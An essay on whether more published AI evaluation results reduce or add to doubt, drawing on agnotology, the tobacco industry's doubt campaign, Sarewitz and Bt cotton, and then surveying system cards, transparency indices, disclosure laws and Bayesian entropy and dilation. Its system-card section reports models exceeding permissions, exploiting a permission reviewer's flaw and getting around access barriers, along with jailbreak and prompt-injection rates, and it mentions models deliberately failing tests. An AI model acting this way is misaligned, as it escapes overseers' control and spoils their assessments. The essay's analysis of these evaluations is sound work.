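# Does Publishing More AI Evaluation Results Reduce Uncertainty or Add to Doubt?

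## What does it mean to say that more knowledge can bring more doubt?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish many of the results. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as write working software. A safety evaluation tests whether a model causes or contributes to harm, or acts against the intentions of its developer or users. The developer releases the model with a system card or model card, which is a report on the model's testing, limits and safeguards. These reports can now run to hundreds of pages for a single model, and outside evaluators publish more results.

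Some historians and sociologists of science argue that people can become more doubtful as findings accumulate, although we would naturally expect more published results to leave readers better informed. Their standard examples are cigarettes, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops.

Whether more knowledge can bring more doubt depends largely on what "uncertainty" means, and the word has at least three meanings. The first is how unsure one reader is about a specific question, such as whether a certain model can finish a week-long programming project without help. A reader who puts the chance at 50% is as unsure as possible, while one at 95% or 5% is fairly sure. The second is how much readers disagree. If one reader is at 95% and another at 5%, neither has much doubt, but they disagree almost completely. The third is how many questions remain open. A good test might settle the programming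 question but leave readers wondering whether the code is secure and whether the result holds for older programming languages. One kind of uncertainty can rise while another falls, so a claim that uncertainty increased is unclear unless we know which kind.

### The study of ignorance

Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions produce and maintain ignorance and doubt, through neglect, selection, secrecy or design. The linguist Iain Boal coined the word in 1992 at the request of Robert Proctor, a historian of science. Proctor wanted a name for ignorance that has a history and could have turned out otherwise. An older word, agnoiology, usually referred to things that people cannot know even in principle.

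In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), the collection that launched the term, Proctor sorts ignorance into three kinds and admits that the division is somewhat arbitrary. Ignorance as a native state, the kind scientists usually have in mind, is not knowing what nobody has learned yet. Ignorance as selective choice comes from looking in one place and therefore not in another. In Schiebinger's example, European voyagers brought home the potato, and quinine for malaria, but left behind the plants that women in the colonies used to end pregnancies, because their governments wanted growing populations. Possibly nobody decided to suppress that knowledge. Ignorance as a strategic ploy is deliberate, because somebody knows a thing and works to keep other people from knowing it or being sure of it. Trade secrets and military classification are examples. The magnetic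 stripes on the sea floor, which helped persuade geologists that continents drift, were a military secret until the 1950s, and Proctor thinks geologists could have accepted the theory years earlier without the secrecy.

In discussing selective choice, Proctor asks whether science gradually lights up a box of fixed size, or whether "darkness grow[s] as fast as the light". He leaves the question open, noting only that both images are common. The underlying worry is that attention is limited, so choosing to study one thing means neglecting many others. That is a reasonable worry about the number of open questions, but it gives no reason to think that someone who reads ten careful studies of a single question will end up less sure of the answer.

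### How the cigarette companies kept a question open

The usual example of that more startling possibility is the American tobacco industry, whose campaign Proctor reconstructs largely from the companies' own documents. By the early 1950s there was a great deal of evidence that cigarettes were killing tens of thousands of people a year. The companies answered that nobody had yet proved it, and they wanted to be able to keep saying so for decades.

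Cigarette companies began by calling for more research. They argued that cancer is a complicated disease with many causes, so a responsible person would keep an open mind until scientists had looked into all of them. This was clever because it made the companies look cautious and their critics look as if they wanted to shut down inquiry.

The tobacco companies then paid for research. In 1954 the industry announced its Tobacco Industry Research Committee with full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly on basic biochemistry, and very little of the work addressed whether smoking makes people ill. The findings hardly mattered to the companies, which needed the spending so that they could tell the public, and later the courts, that they were studying the problem.

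Meanwhile the Tobacco Institute, a lobbying body that grew out of the committee in 1958, publicised causes of cancer other than tobacco. Its newsletter went to hundreds of thousands of physicians and carried headlines such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Readers learned about viruses, genes, air pollution and the feather mites that bird keepers breathe in.

All of this rested on a standard of proof that no study could meet. When epidemiologists showed that smokers died of lung cancer more often, the companies called the work mere statistics. They called pathologists' autopsy findings anecdotes. They said the proper test was experiments on animals, though they knew that small animals do not get cancer from breathing smoke, because the disease takes twenty years or more to develop in people and rats do not live that long. When researchers produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the shaved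 backs of mice, the industry conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". That left deliberate experiments on people, which nobody could ethically run.

Much of what the newsletter's readers learned was true. Viruses do cause bronchitis, and dirty city air is bad for lungs. A physician who read every issue would have learned many facts about lung disease and might well have become less sure about cigarettes, so knowledge and doubt could rise together. But the doubt came from how the editors chose the facts, and a reader who knew how they chose them would have had little reason to change their mind about smoking.

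The campaign's purpose is easier to establish than its effect. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 internal memo that "doubt is our product". Proctor cites a 1966 Harris poll, taken two years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, in which fewer than half of adults regarded smoking as a "major" cause of lung cancer. That is consistent with a successful campaign, but we can't know what the poll would have found without one. The industry's defenders have also pointed to a company document from the 1970s suggesting that the public trusted the industry much less than it trusted medical groups.

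Two smaller stories in the chapter are about disclosure. In the first, tobacco companies helped draft and push through US laws in 1998 and 2000 that gave them access to the raw data behind federally funded studies. The companies wanted to look for flaws in research on smoking, and Proctor concludes that transparency can serve organised deceit. In the second, corporate lawyers had long overwhelmed their opponents by handing over more documents than anyone could read. This tactic backfired once tens of millions of tobacco documents went online, where people could search them instead of having to read them all.

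### Where the general claim comes from

Popular definitions of agnotology often extend the word to any situation where more knowledge of a subject creates greater uncertainty. This broader sense doesn't seem to come from Proctor, whose founding chapter never defines the word that way.

Proctor makes only a few related remarks. One, that "two new questions arise for every one answered", is about the number of open questions, and Proctor notes with some amusement that this keeps scientists in business. Proctor also quotes a line about an "ignorance" explosion in the middle of the information explosion, and cites a 1991 finding by the media analyst Sut Jhally that the more television people had watched about the Gulf War, the more misinformed they were about it. Being misinformed is different from being in doubt, since a misinformed person may have no doubts at all. Near the end, in a list of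 topics for further thought, Proctor asks "when does knowledge create ignorance?" but does not answer.

The publisher's description of the sequel, Proctor and Schiebinger's *Ignorance Unmasked* (2025), doesn't include the claim that more knowledge can bring more doubt either. It adds deep fakes, obsolete data and the algorithmic spread of misinformation to the list of cases, but the guiding questions are still why people don't know what they don't know and what obstacles stand in their way. Agnotology's founders present ignorance as mostly the result of somebody hiding, neglecting or drowning out knowledge.

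### Sarewitz and the excess of objectivity

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that more science can make political disputes worse even when nobody lies or does bad science. Governments had set up large research programmes on climate change, nuclear waste and biotechnology partly to settle such disputes, but dispute and gridlock often grew as the research went on.

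In rough outline, Sarewitz argues that nature is complicated enough to support many disciplines, each with its own methods and sound results. These results form a single picture when causes and effects are simple and well established. Otherwise, there is no neutral way to combine them, so people have to choose which results to rely on, and they do so partly by their values and interests. With enough results available, people can find respectable support for most positions, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". Further research then gives every side more results to choose from.

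On this view, scientists are in the same position as everyone else, because their training disposes them to see some things as important and others as irrelevant. In 2001 two ecologists at Berkeley reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, judged the paper worthless by the laboratory standards of genetic engineering. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plants in the wild, agreed that the second half was weak but thought the first half was well supported.

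Even a count can become more doubtful when people examine it closely. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush's certified margin in Florida was 537 votes, and officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because the ballots seemed to show no vote, or more than one. An unofficial recount by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for deciding which ballots were valid, and more careful counting could not have settled which rule to use.

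Sarewitz's most detailed example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. Field studies in the early 1980s suggested 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later research sponsored by the Department of Energy lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, which was low enough for the site to pass the safety standard. That estimate stood for more than a decade. Then, under pressure from outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel and sampled the rock directly. The water there contained traces of atmospheric nuclear tests, so it had travelled 300 metres down in less than fifty years. Seven outside experts then put the rate, with 95% probability, between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the water analysis gave inconsistent results. Sarewitz remarks that after twenty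 years of work, the uncertainty seemed only to have grown.

Uncertainty did grow, in that the range got wider. But a reader in 1990 would have been confident of a figure that was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, while a reader after the tunnel was less confident and very likely closer to the truth. Another of Sarewitz's cases is similar. US government seismologists gave a 95% probability that an earthquake would strike near Parkfield, California, by 1993, and ten years after that deadline it still had not come. Sarewitz suspects that they would have stated less certainty if the forecast had been for San Francisco, where more people would have checked their work. That may well be true, and the extra doubt would have been an improvement here.

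The broader claim, that research inflames disputes, is harder to test. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in *Slate*, points out that the American fight over global warming was more bitter than ever after twenty years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research. But the article also mentions the failed Copenhagen climate conference, stubborn partisanship in Congress and newly found errors in an official UN report, any of which might have embittered people. Research money also tends to go to subjects that people are already fighting about. In at least one case, the damage that certain industrial gases did to the ozone layer, science and policy moved together, which counts against the claim. Sarewitz attributes this to the problem's unusually simple cause, to friendly diplomacy and to the arrival of substitutes for the gases. The paper also acknowledges that more research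 can somewhat reduce uncertainty about a well-bounded problem. So the argument is strongest for broad questions on which people want different things, and weak for narrow ones with an agreed method of measurement.

Sarewitz's argument is also mainly about disagreement. He uses "uncertainty" for the width of an estimate, the failure of disciplines to agree and the discovery of new unknowns, and what holds for one of these need not hold for the others. The paper itself includes an example of this confusion. Between 2001 and 2003, Sarewitz sat on a US National Research Council panel that was writing a report on climate. The draft warned that further research might not soon reduce the uncertainty in climate projections. Reviewers fairly complained that the panel was using the word in many senses without defining them, and they had the panel delete the discussion. The published report no longer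 had the word in its title but still used it in several senses.

### Missing information and conflicting information

The anthropologist Glenn Stone raised a different objection, to the word agnotology itself, in the chapter "Biosecurity in the Age of Genetic Engineering" in *Bioinsecurity and Vulnerability* (2014). According to second-hand accounts of the chapter, Stone argued that work promoting tobacco left people confused rather than lacking knowledge. Smokers in the 1960s had heard that cigarettes cause cancer, but they had also heard many reasons to doubt it. Stone proposed the word "ainigmology", from the Greek for a riddle, for the production of confusion.

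This complaint about Proctor is only half fair, since Proctor's strategic kind of ignorance explicitly includes doubt and uncertainty. Few people seem to need the new word, but the distinction is still useful because someone who lacks information needs different help from someone who has too many conflicting reports.

Stone's own field of study has both problems at once. Bt cotton is cotton with an added bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars. India approved it in 2002, and *Biotechnology, Schismogenesis, and the Demise of Uncertainty* (Stone, 2015) describes a rush of studies with contradictory results within a year. Campaigners reported that the crop had failed. Researchers with ties to the seed industry reported large gains, and one industry-linked account put the benefit to India at $3.2 billion in five years. Estimates of the reduction in pesticide use ranged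 from 20% to 83%.

Nobody had a good measure of how much cotton the same farmers would have grown without the new seed. National yields nearly doubled between 2002 and 2012, from 247 to 488 kilograms per hectare, and many writers credited Bt cotton. But 61% of that rise came in 2003 and 2004, when Bt seed covered 1.2% and then 5.6% of the cotton land. From 2006 to 2008, as its share rose steeply to 81%, yields barely changed. The political scientist Ronald Herring replied that farmers had been planting illegal Bt seed before it appeared in official figures. Stone answers that the main illegal brand had left the market before the 2002 season, a year before the surge began. Other things were changing too, including pesticides, irrigation and ordinary hybrid seeds. After farmers in the four villages where Stone worked adopted the seed, yields rose by 18% and pesticide use fell by 55%, but Stone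 declines to say how much of the rise in yields was due to the seed.

Stone found that this muddle produced certainty rather than doubt. Campaigners and scientists alike wrote as though the matter were closed, and each side grew more extreme in response to the other, a self-feeding split that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called "schismogenesis." Disagreement was enormous, yet individual partisans had less doubt than the evidence warranted. Stone's examples come from people already in the dispute, who may have been more certain than an ordinary reader would be. A few reviewers of the whole literature did call the results inconclusive.

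Another survey of the usual design would have added one more figure to the dispute without resolving it. To settle the effect on yields, researchers needed comparable farmers growing ordinary cotton alongside the new kind, in the same seasons and with the same care. Indian farmers had grown the two side by side for only a few years, and by 2008 Stone could not find any seed in the district without the added gene.

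## What do AI developers publish about their models?

People who compare AI models have an advantage over the researchers who studied Indian cotton, because they can give two models exactly the same task. Developers publish a great deal about their models, but little of it compares models on the same task.

A major model release in late 2026 usually comes with a system card and a launch page, which advertises the model and includes benchmark scores. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it also published a short *Safety overview* that repeats the card's opening pages.

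How much readers learn depends on which of these documents they open. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.4% for Sol at maximum effort on what appears to be the same test. It also explains that the test had only two planted targets and unusually difficult hacking puzzles, so Astra's zero doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use. That warning matters more than the difference between Sol's two scores, and customers who read only the launch page will probably miss it.

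### Inside a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a fairly typical card. The company published it on 7 October, when it released Sol to paying ChatGPT customers and Luna to free users. Both models are smaller relatives of Astra, and their card builds on Astra's and shares many of its tests. Bao (2026) gives many of the card's figures in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

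The Astra card opens with three paragraphs on data and training, which contain no figures. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets", filtered them to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to reason.

To measure how its models handle harmful requests, OpenAI takes difficult conversations from real use and reports the share that a model handles safely. It chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also estimates how often the model misbehaves in normal use, which an ordinary reader would probably rather know. The company reran old ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment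 policy. It had made similar forecasts for the previous model, but couldn't fairly check whether they had come true because it had since changed the method so much.

Developers also publish results on robustness, meaning how well a model resists attempts to misuse it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file for an AI agent to read and obey. Bao reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on OpenAI's prompt injection test and Luna scored 95.80%.

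Scores like these depend heavily on what the tester counts. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in OpenAI's own test. Gray Swan, an outside firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, since an attack that works 0.21% of the time will work at least once in 15 independent attempts about 3% of the time. The rest may come from Gray Swan's choice of attacks, which it took from its own public contests.

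The health section includes HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On the version for clinicians, this lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Another section covers factual errors. For it, OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

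The alignment section covers whether the models do what their developer and users intend. In one test, an automatic reviewer refuses a model permission to run a command, and the testers watch what the model does next. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol and Luna never did. In another test, the model meets a warning or a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-6 Sol got around the restriction 28% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

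A month earlier, though, the Astra card had reported 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test with the same name. The two figures may not conflict, because OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests on 22 September, and the September figure counts attempts to get around a barrier, while Bao describes the October one as counting successes. Even so, a reader who had noted the first figure would have had to discard it.

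The ratings for dangerous capabilities are judgements that test scores inform but don't determine. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for skill at hacking, at biology and chemistry, and at improving AI itself. OpenAI rated both Sol and Luna High in the first two areas and below High in the third. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, Sol scored 82.62% and Luna 44.66%, but both got the same hacking rating. Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI rated it Critical.

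*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), an OpenAI post from 7 August, partly describes how the company reaches such a rating. OpenAI had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By the release in September, it had decided that Astra did reach that level. An outsider with access to the model could check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark. The rating is much harder to check, and it determines which safeguards OpenAI's policy requires.

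The length and order of a card's sections also change from one release to the next. Judging by their tables of contents, the July card has about 17 pages on alignment, including how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has about 50 pages on the same subjects. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, the ratings moved from the back of the document to near the front.

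OpenAI also edits cards after publishing them. In the month after Astra's release, it corrected the HealthBench scores, which came from a faulty test setup, removed a chart it thought was confusing, added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests, and attached appendices on other products. These were mostly improvements, and OpenAI listed them in a change log. But people who read the card on the first day would have to check it again to learn that some of its figures were wrong. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page recently listed eight new documents, three of which were addenda to earlier ones.

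### How much there is to read, and how little of it lines up

For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post on the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards. The cards total roughly 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. They report an average of about 30,700 words for system cards, which presumably leaves out the shorter documents, since the average across all 22 is about 21,600. Free Systems' online collection, *Model Cards*, has since grown to 28 cards from nine developers, and lists the Astra card at 28,000 words.

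The cards' length is more of a problem because they cover different topics. Campsie and colleagues found that some are mostly about capability benchmarks, while others give far more space to safety tests or to how the developer decided to release the model. The number of numerical tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Two cards can both have long tables of results but share relatively few tests. There is often a decent reason for this, because developers write new tests when the old ones no longer measure what they care about or when leading models all score near the maximum.

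Even when two developers use the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable. According to Campsie and colleagues, developers can differ in the version of the benchmark they use, the subset of tasks they run, how much reasoning they let the model do, and their scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task.

Settings can also differ within a single company's report. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the limit of what the model can do. Both choices make sense, but they leave the reader without safety and capability results for the same setting.

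Companies differ widely in how much they publish. Anthropic's reports are the longest on average in the Free Systems collection. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes book-length reviews of system cards, called OpenAI's July card "a light read" and complained that it lacked many things that Anthropic's cards include. Elon Musk's company xAI did not publish an extensive card until August 2026, for Grok 4.6, so there is little to compare for earlier Grok models.

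Not all of those words are informative. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the November card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips many results that look as anyone would expect and that OpenAI has to include in case something goes wrong. Including them is reasonable, since a routine result is reassuring to have on record, but it makes the number of pages a poor guide to how much a reader will learn.

### What the transparency index measures

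*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) lists facts that AI developers ought to disclose and checks which ones they do. It scores ten developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. The indicators fall into three groups of roughly equal size, which cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how the company distributes it and people use it.

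*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, came out in December and reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the drop from 58 may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition had new indicators and included some companies for the first time.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, scored highest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a very good one. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and spent more time discussing them with the researchers, scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how hard each company tried to do well.

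A company could double the length of its system card and barely change its score, because many of the indicators are unrelated to test results. Developers who let anyone download their models don't necessarily disclose more about how they made them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can at least run their own tests on a downloaded model, which a closed developer's system card doesn't let them do. But published benchmark results leave many questions about how these models were made unanswered.

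### Who else writes about a model

A system card is the developer's own account of a model, and it has to serve customers, researchers, journalists and regulators. Developers also write risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how much danger their models pose, using test results as part of the evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports mainly for people who want to check its reasoning about severe risks.

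Third-party evaluators write their own reports, but some of their work reaches the public through the developer's card. OpenAI's July card has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The sections on their tests of alignment, monitoring and models that underperform on purpose total about three pages out of around 80. A short section can still contain an important finding, but the developer controls its length.

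Some organisations publish leaderboards that rank many developers' models together, mostly for people choosing which one to use. One example is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which reduces a model's results to a single score. In Mozilla's account of the rankings on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open ones the next four. Leaderboards make it much easier to compare models across companies than system cards do, but they leave out most of the detail. Test settings also still matter. Mozilla notes that two of the leading closed models got their scores as complete products with fallbacks, meaning that another model could handle some requests.

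### What the law requires

Until recently, developers published all this voluntarily. The law now requires them to disclose some of it, but part of what they must disclose goes only to governments.

| Law | What developers must publish | What they give the government |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models in internal use |
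| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the content used in training, and in some cases summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request, full safety reports on the most capable models, and reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must explain in a framework how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the statute defines roughly as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The report that comes with a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of those risks, give the results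 and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they describe and justify what they removed.

California's law doesn't specify which tests developers must run or how to set them up. Two companies could obey it and publish reports with no test in common. The law should make it harder for a large developer to release a model without a card, which xAI's late start suggests some would do, but it does little about the problem that Campsie and colleagues describe.

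In Europe, a public summary of training content fills a gap that system cards leave, but most test results go to regulators and not to the public. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their tests and results and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, though some open-source models are exempt. Developers of the most capable models can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each such model, including its evaluations and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They have to publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks, so AI Office officials may have much better evidence about a model than outside researchers trying to check the developer's claims.

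## Can a rational reader end up less certain after more evidence?

Better evidence usually makes a careful reader more certain, but not always, and probability theory defines the exceptions fairly precisely. The theory describes an idealised reader who assigns a probability to each possibility and revises these probabilities using Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a result should shift a belief, given how likely that result was under each possibility. Nobody reasons quite like this, but if even a perfect reasoner can end up with more doubt, then doubt alone can't show that a report was misleading or that its readers were foolish.

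### Entropy, and why evidence lowers it on average

Entropy is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no question on which a reader puts the chance of "yes" at p, the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and 0 when the reader is certain either way. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a reader who is 99% sure of a false claim has very low entropy.

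A single result can leave a rational reader less certain, but a basic theorem of information theory shows that evidence never raises uncertainty, measured as entropy, on average. This average weights each possible result by how likely the reader thinks it is. Average entropy falls unless the evidence has no bearing on the question, in which case it stays the same.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. An evaluator runs a test that detects the capability 80% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have the capability and 40 of those would test positive. Of the other 950, 95 would test positive by mistake. So 40 of the 135 positives, or about 30%, are real.

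| | Chance of this result | Chance that the model has the capability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| After a positive result | 13.5% | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| After a negative result | 86.5% | 1.2% | 0.09 bits |
| Average over both results | | 5% | 0.20 bits |

A positive result triples the reader's uncertainty, because the reader was fairly sure that the model was harmless and now has a good reason to doubt it. If a second, independent test of the same quality is also positive, the chance that the model is harmful rises to 77% and entropy falls to 0.78 bits. After a third positive result, the chance is 96% and entropy is 0.22 bits. Anyone who moves in small steps from a confident "no" to a confident "yes" has to pass through 50%, where uncertainty is highest.

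The theorem holds because the entropy curve is an arch, so a straight line between any two points on it runs below the curve. The two possible beliefs after the test, 30% and 1.2%, average to the reader's original 5% when weighted by their probabilities. The average entropy after the test therefore lies on the line between the curve's points at 30% and 1.2%, directly below the entropy before the test.

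Evidence that reduces uncertainty on average can still increase it most of the time. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a model can do something, and the test never gives false alarms but detects the ability only half the time. There is a 40% chance that the model passes, which proves it has the ability. There is a 60% chance that it fails, which lowers the reader's confidence to 67% and raises entropy from 0.72 to 0.92 bits. The reader is therefore more likely than not to end up less certain, even though average entropy falls to 0.55 bits. Someone who remembers only how most reports left them feeling could easily conclude that the reports weren't helping.

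In *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, climate researchers Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013) use "disconcerting learning" for cases in which better knowledge produces more uncertainty. They argue that estimates of climate sensitivity, or how strongly the planet warms in response to added carbon dioxide, are prone to it.

### When the assumptions fail

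The theorem applies to a fixed question, a fixed list of possible answers, and a test whose reliability the reader knows. Every model of uncertain reasoning makes assumptions like these. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, someone draws marbles from an urn to estimate the mix of colours, assuming that they can see the colours properly and that one draw doesn't affect the next. Readers of AI test results often can't assume as much.

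A report can reduce uncertainty about one question while raising another. A reader who starts by asking whether a model can find security flaws in software may finish the report wondering whether criminals could use it to rob a bank. If the report reduces uncertainty about the first question from 0.29 bits to 0.09 but leaves the reader at 50% on the second, which had never occurred to them, they can now name more than one bit of uncertainty. The theorem still holds for the first question.

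A new possible answer raises uncertainty more, because it can undo what the reader had already learned. The reader who saw a negative test result now puts the chance of the dangerous capability at 1.2%. They then read that some models can recognise a test and fail it on purpose. They hadn't considered that possibility, and Bayes' rule can't tell them how to add it, because the rule only redistributes probability among the possibilities already on their list.

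Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose a repair in which the reader always keeps a catch-all on the list, meaning "something I haven't thought of". When a new hypothesis turns up, the reader carves it out of the catch-all and keeps the old hypotheses in the same proportions to one another. Suppose the reader ends up giving 10% to the hypothesis that the model has the capability and hid it, and shrinks the older possibilities by a tenth to make room. The total chance that the model has the capability is now about 11%, and the entropy of that question has risen from 0.09 bits to 0.50, which is higher than it was before anyone ran the test.

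The 10% is awkward because there is no rule for how much probability the reader should give the new idea. Theorists also disagree about whether the old proportions should stay the same. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) drops that requirement, and under its rule a discovery can raise uncertainty because the reader isn't sure what to make of the new idea, or lower it because the reader has learned something about their own blind spots.

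A reader can also lose trust in the test. Suppose they learn that the testers forgot to give the model the tools it needed, so it would have failed whatever its abilities. The negative result is then worthless, and the reader should go back to 5% and 0.29 bits, which is more uncertainty than they had before learning of the mistake.

A more careful reader might have allowed from the start for a 20% chance that the test was broken and always came back negative. The negative result would then have lowered their estimate only to 2.0%, not 1.2%. Once the reader treats the test's reliability as another unknown, the theorem applies again to all the unknowns together. In practice, few people can list everything that might be wrong with a test, so readers will keep getting unpleasant surprises.

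### Dilation

So far the reader has always had a single probability in mind. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a reader with very little evidence should use a range of probabilities instead. A reader who knows nothing about a claim would give it the whole range from 0 to 1. Using ranges has a strange consequence called dilation, in which every possible result of an inquiry widens the range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in 1993.

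The philosopher Roger White turned the best-known example into a puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes. In a simplified version, a friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight. Your friend knows whether some claim, X, is true, but you know nothing about it. Your friend then tells you whether the coin "matches" X. It matches if it landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false.

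Before the report, your probability for heads is exactly 1/2. Let q be the probability of X. The coin matches if it lands heads and X is true, which has probability q/2, or if it lands tails and X is false, which has probability (1 − q)/2. These add up to 1/2. So if your friend reports a match, the probability of heads is q/2 divided by 1/2, which is q. If your friend reports no match, it is 1 − q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens your probability for heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

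A developer's statement that a result was "in line with expectations" is a little like this if the reader doesn't know what the developer expected. Unlike X, which is unrelated to the coin, the developer's expectations are presumably related to the truth.

White thinks the example counts heavily against using ranges. The argument relies on the Reflection Principle, the idea that your present belief should match what you expect to believe later. You know in advance that either answer will leave you at 0 to 1, so by that principle you should already be at 0 to 1 about a coin you know to be fair, which is absurd. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the standard account of ranges can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. Defenders of that account must either give a good reason to reject Reflection or accept that precise probabilities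 are the rational ones in White's case.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation also conflicts with a well-known result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin landed heads. When the probability of heads is 1/2, the bet is worth 10 cents on average. After hearing the friend's report, a cautious person who judges bets by the worst probability in the range would turn it down, so they should be willing to pay a few cents beforehand not to hear the report.

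Defenders of ranges answer that the range is like a committee. Each member has a definite view about X, and so about what a match means, and every member obeys Reflection. The committee spans 0 to 1 after either answer, but the members change places, since those who think X likely will expect heads after a match and tails otherwise. They conclude that the two states differ, and that the objection is mistaken because it rests only on the ends of the range.

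The committee picture also explains why dilation doesn't contradict the entropy theorem. Before the report, every member has one bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards every member has less, except one who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. The others have become surer of different outcomes, so dilation means that the members disagree more, not that any of them is less certain.

Other critics keep the ranges but update them differently. The usual method, the generalised Bayes rule, updates each probability distribution in the set separately. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), prove that two rival rules always give ranges that fall within those from the usual method. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds a further layer of confidence about which probabilities are right, which effectively avoids dilation at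 the top layer, though this depends partly on a conjecture. In practice, the simplest way to limit dilation is to learn something about X. A reader who can narrow q to between 0.4 and 0.6 will have the same range for heads.

### Why twenty similar tests can be worth fewer than two

The reader who had definite numbers went from 5% to 96% after three positive results, but only because the tests were independent. If the second and third tests had reused the first one's questions, they would have repeated its mistakes, and the reader should have stayed near 30% after the first result.

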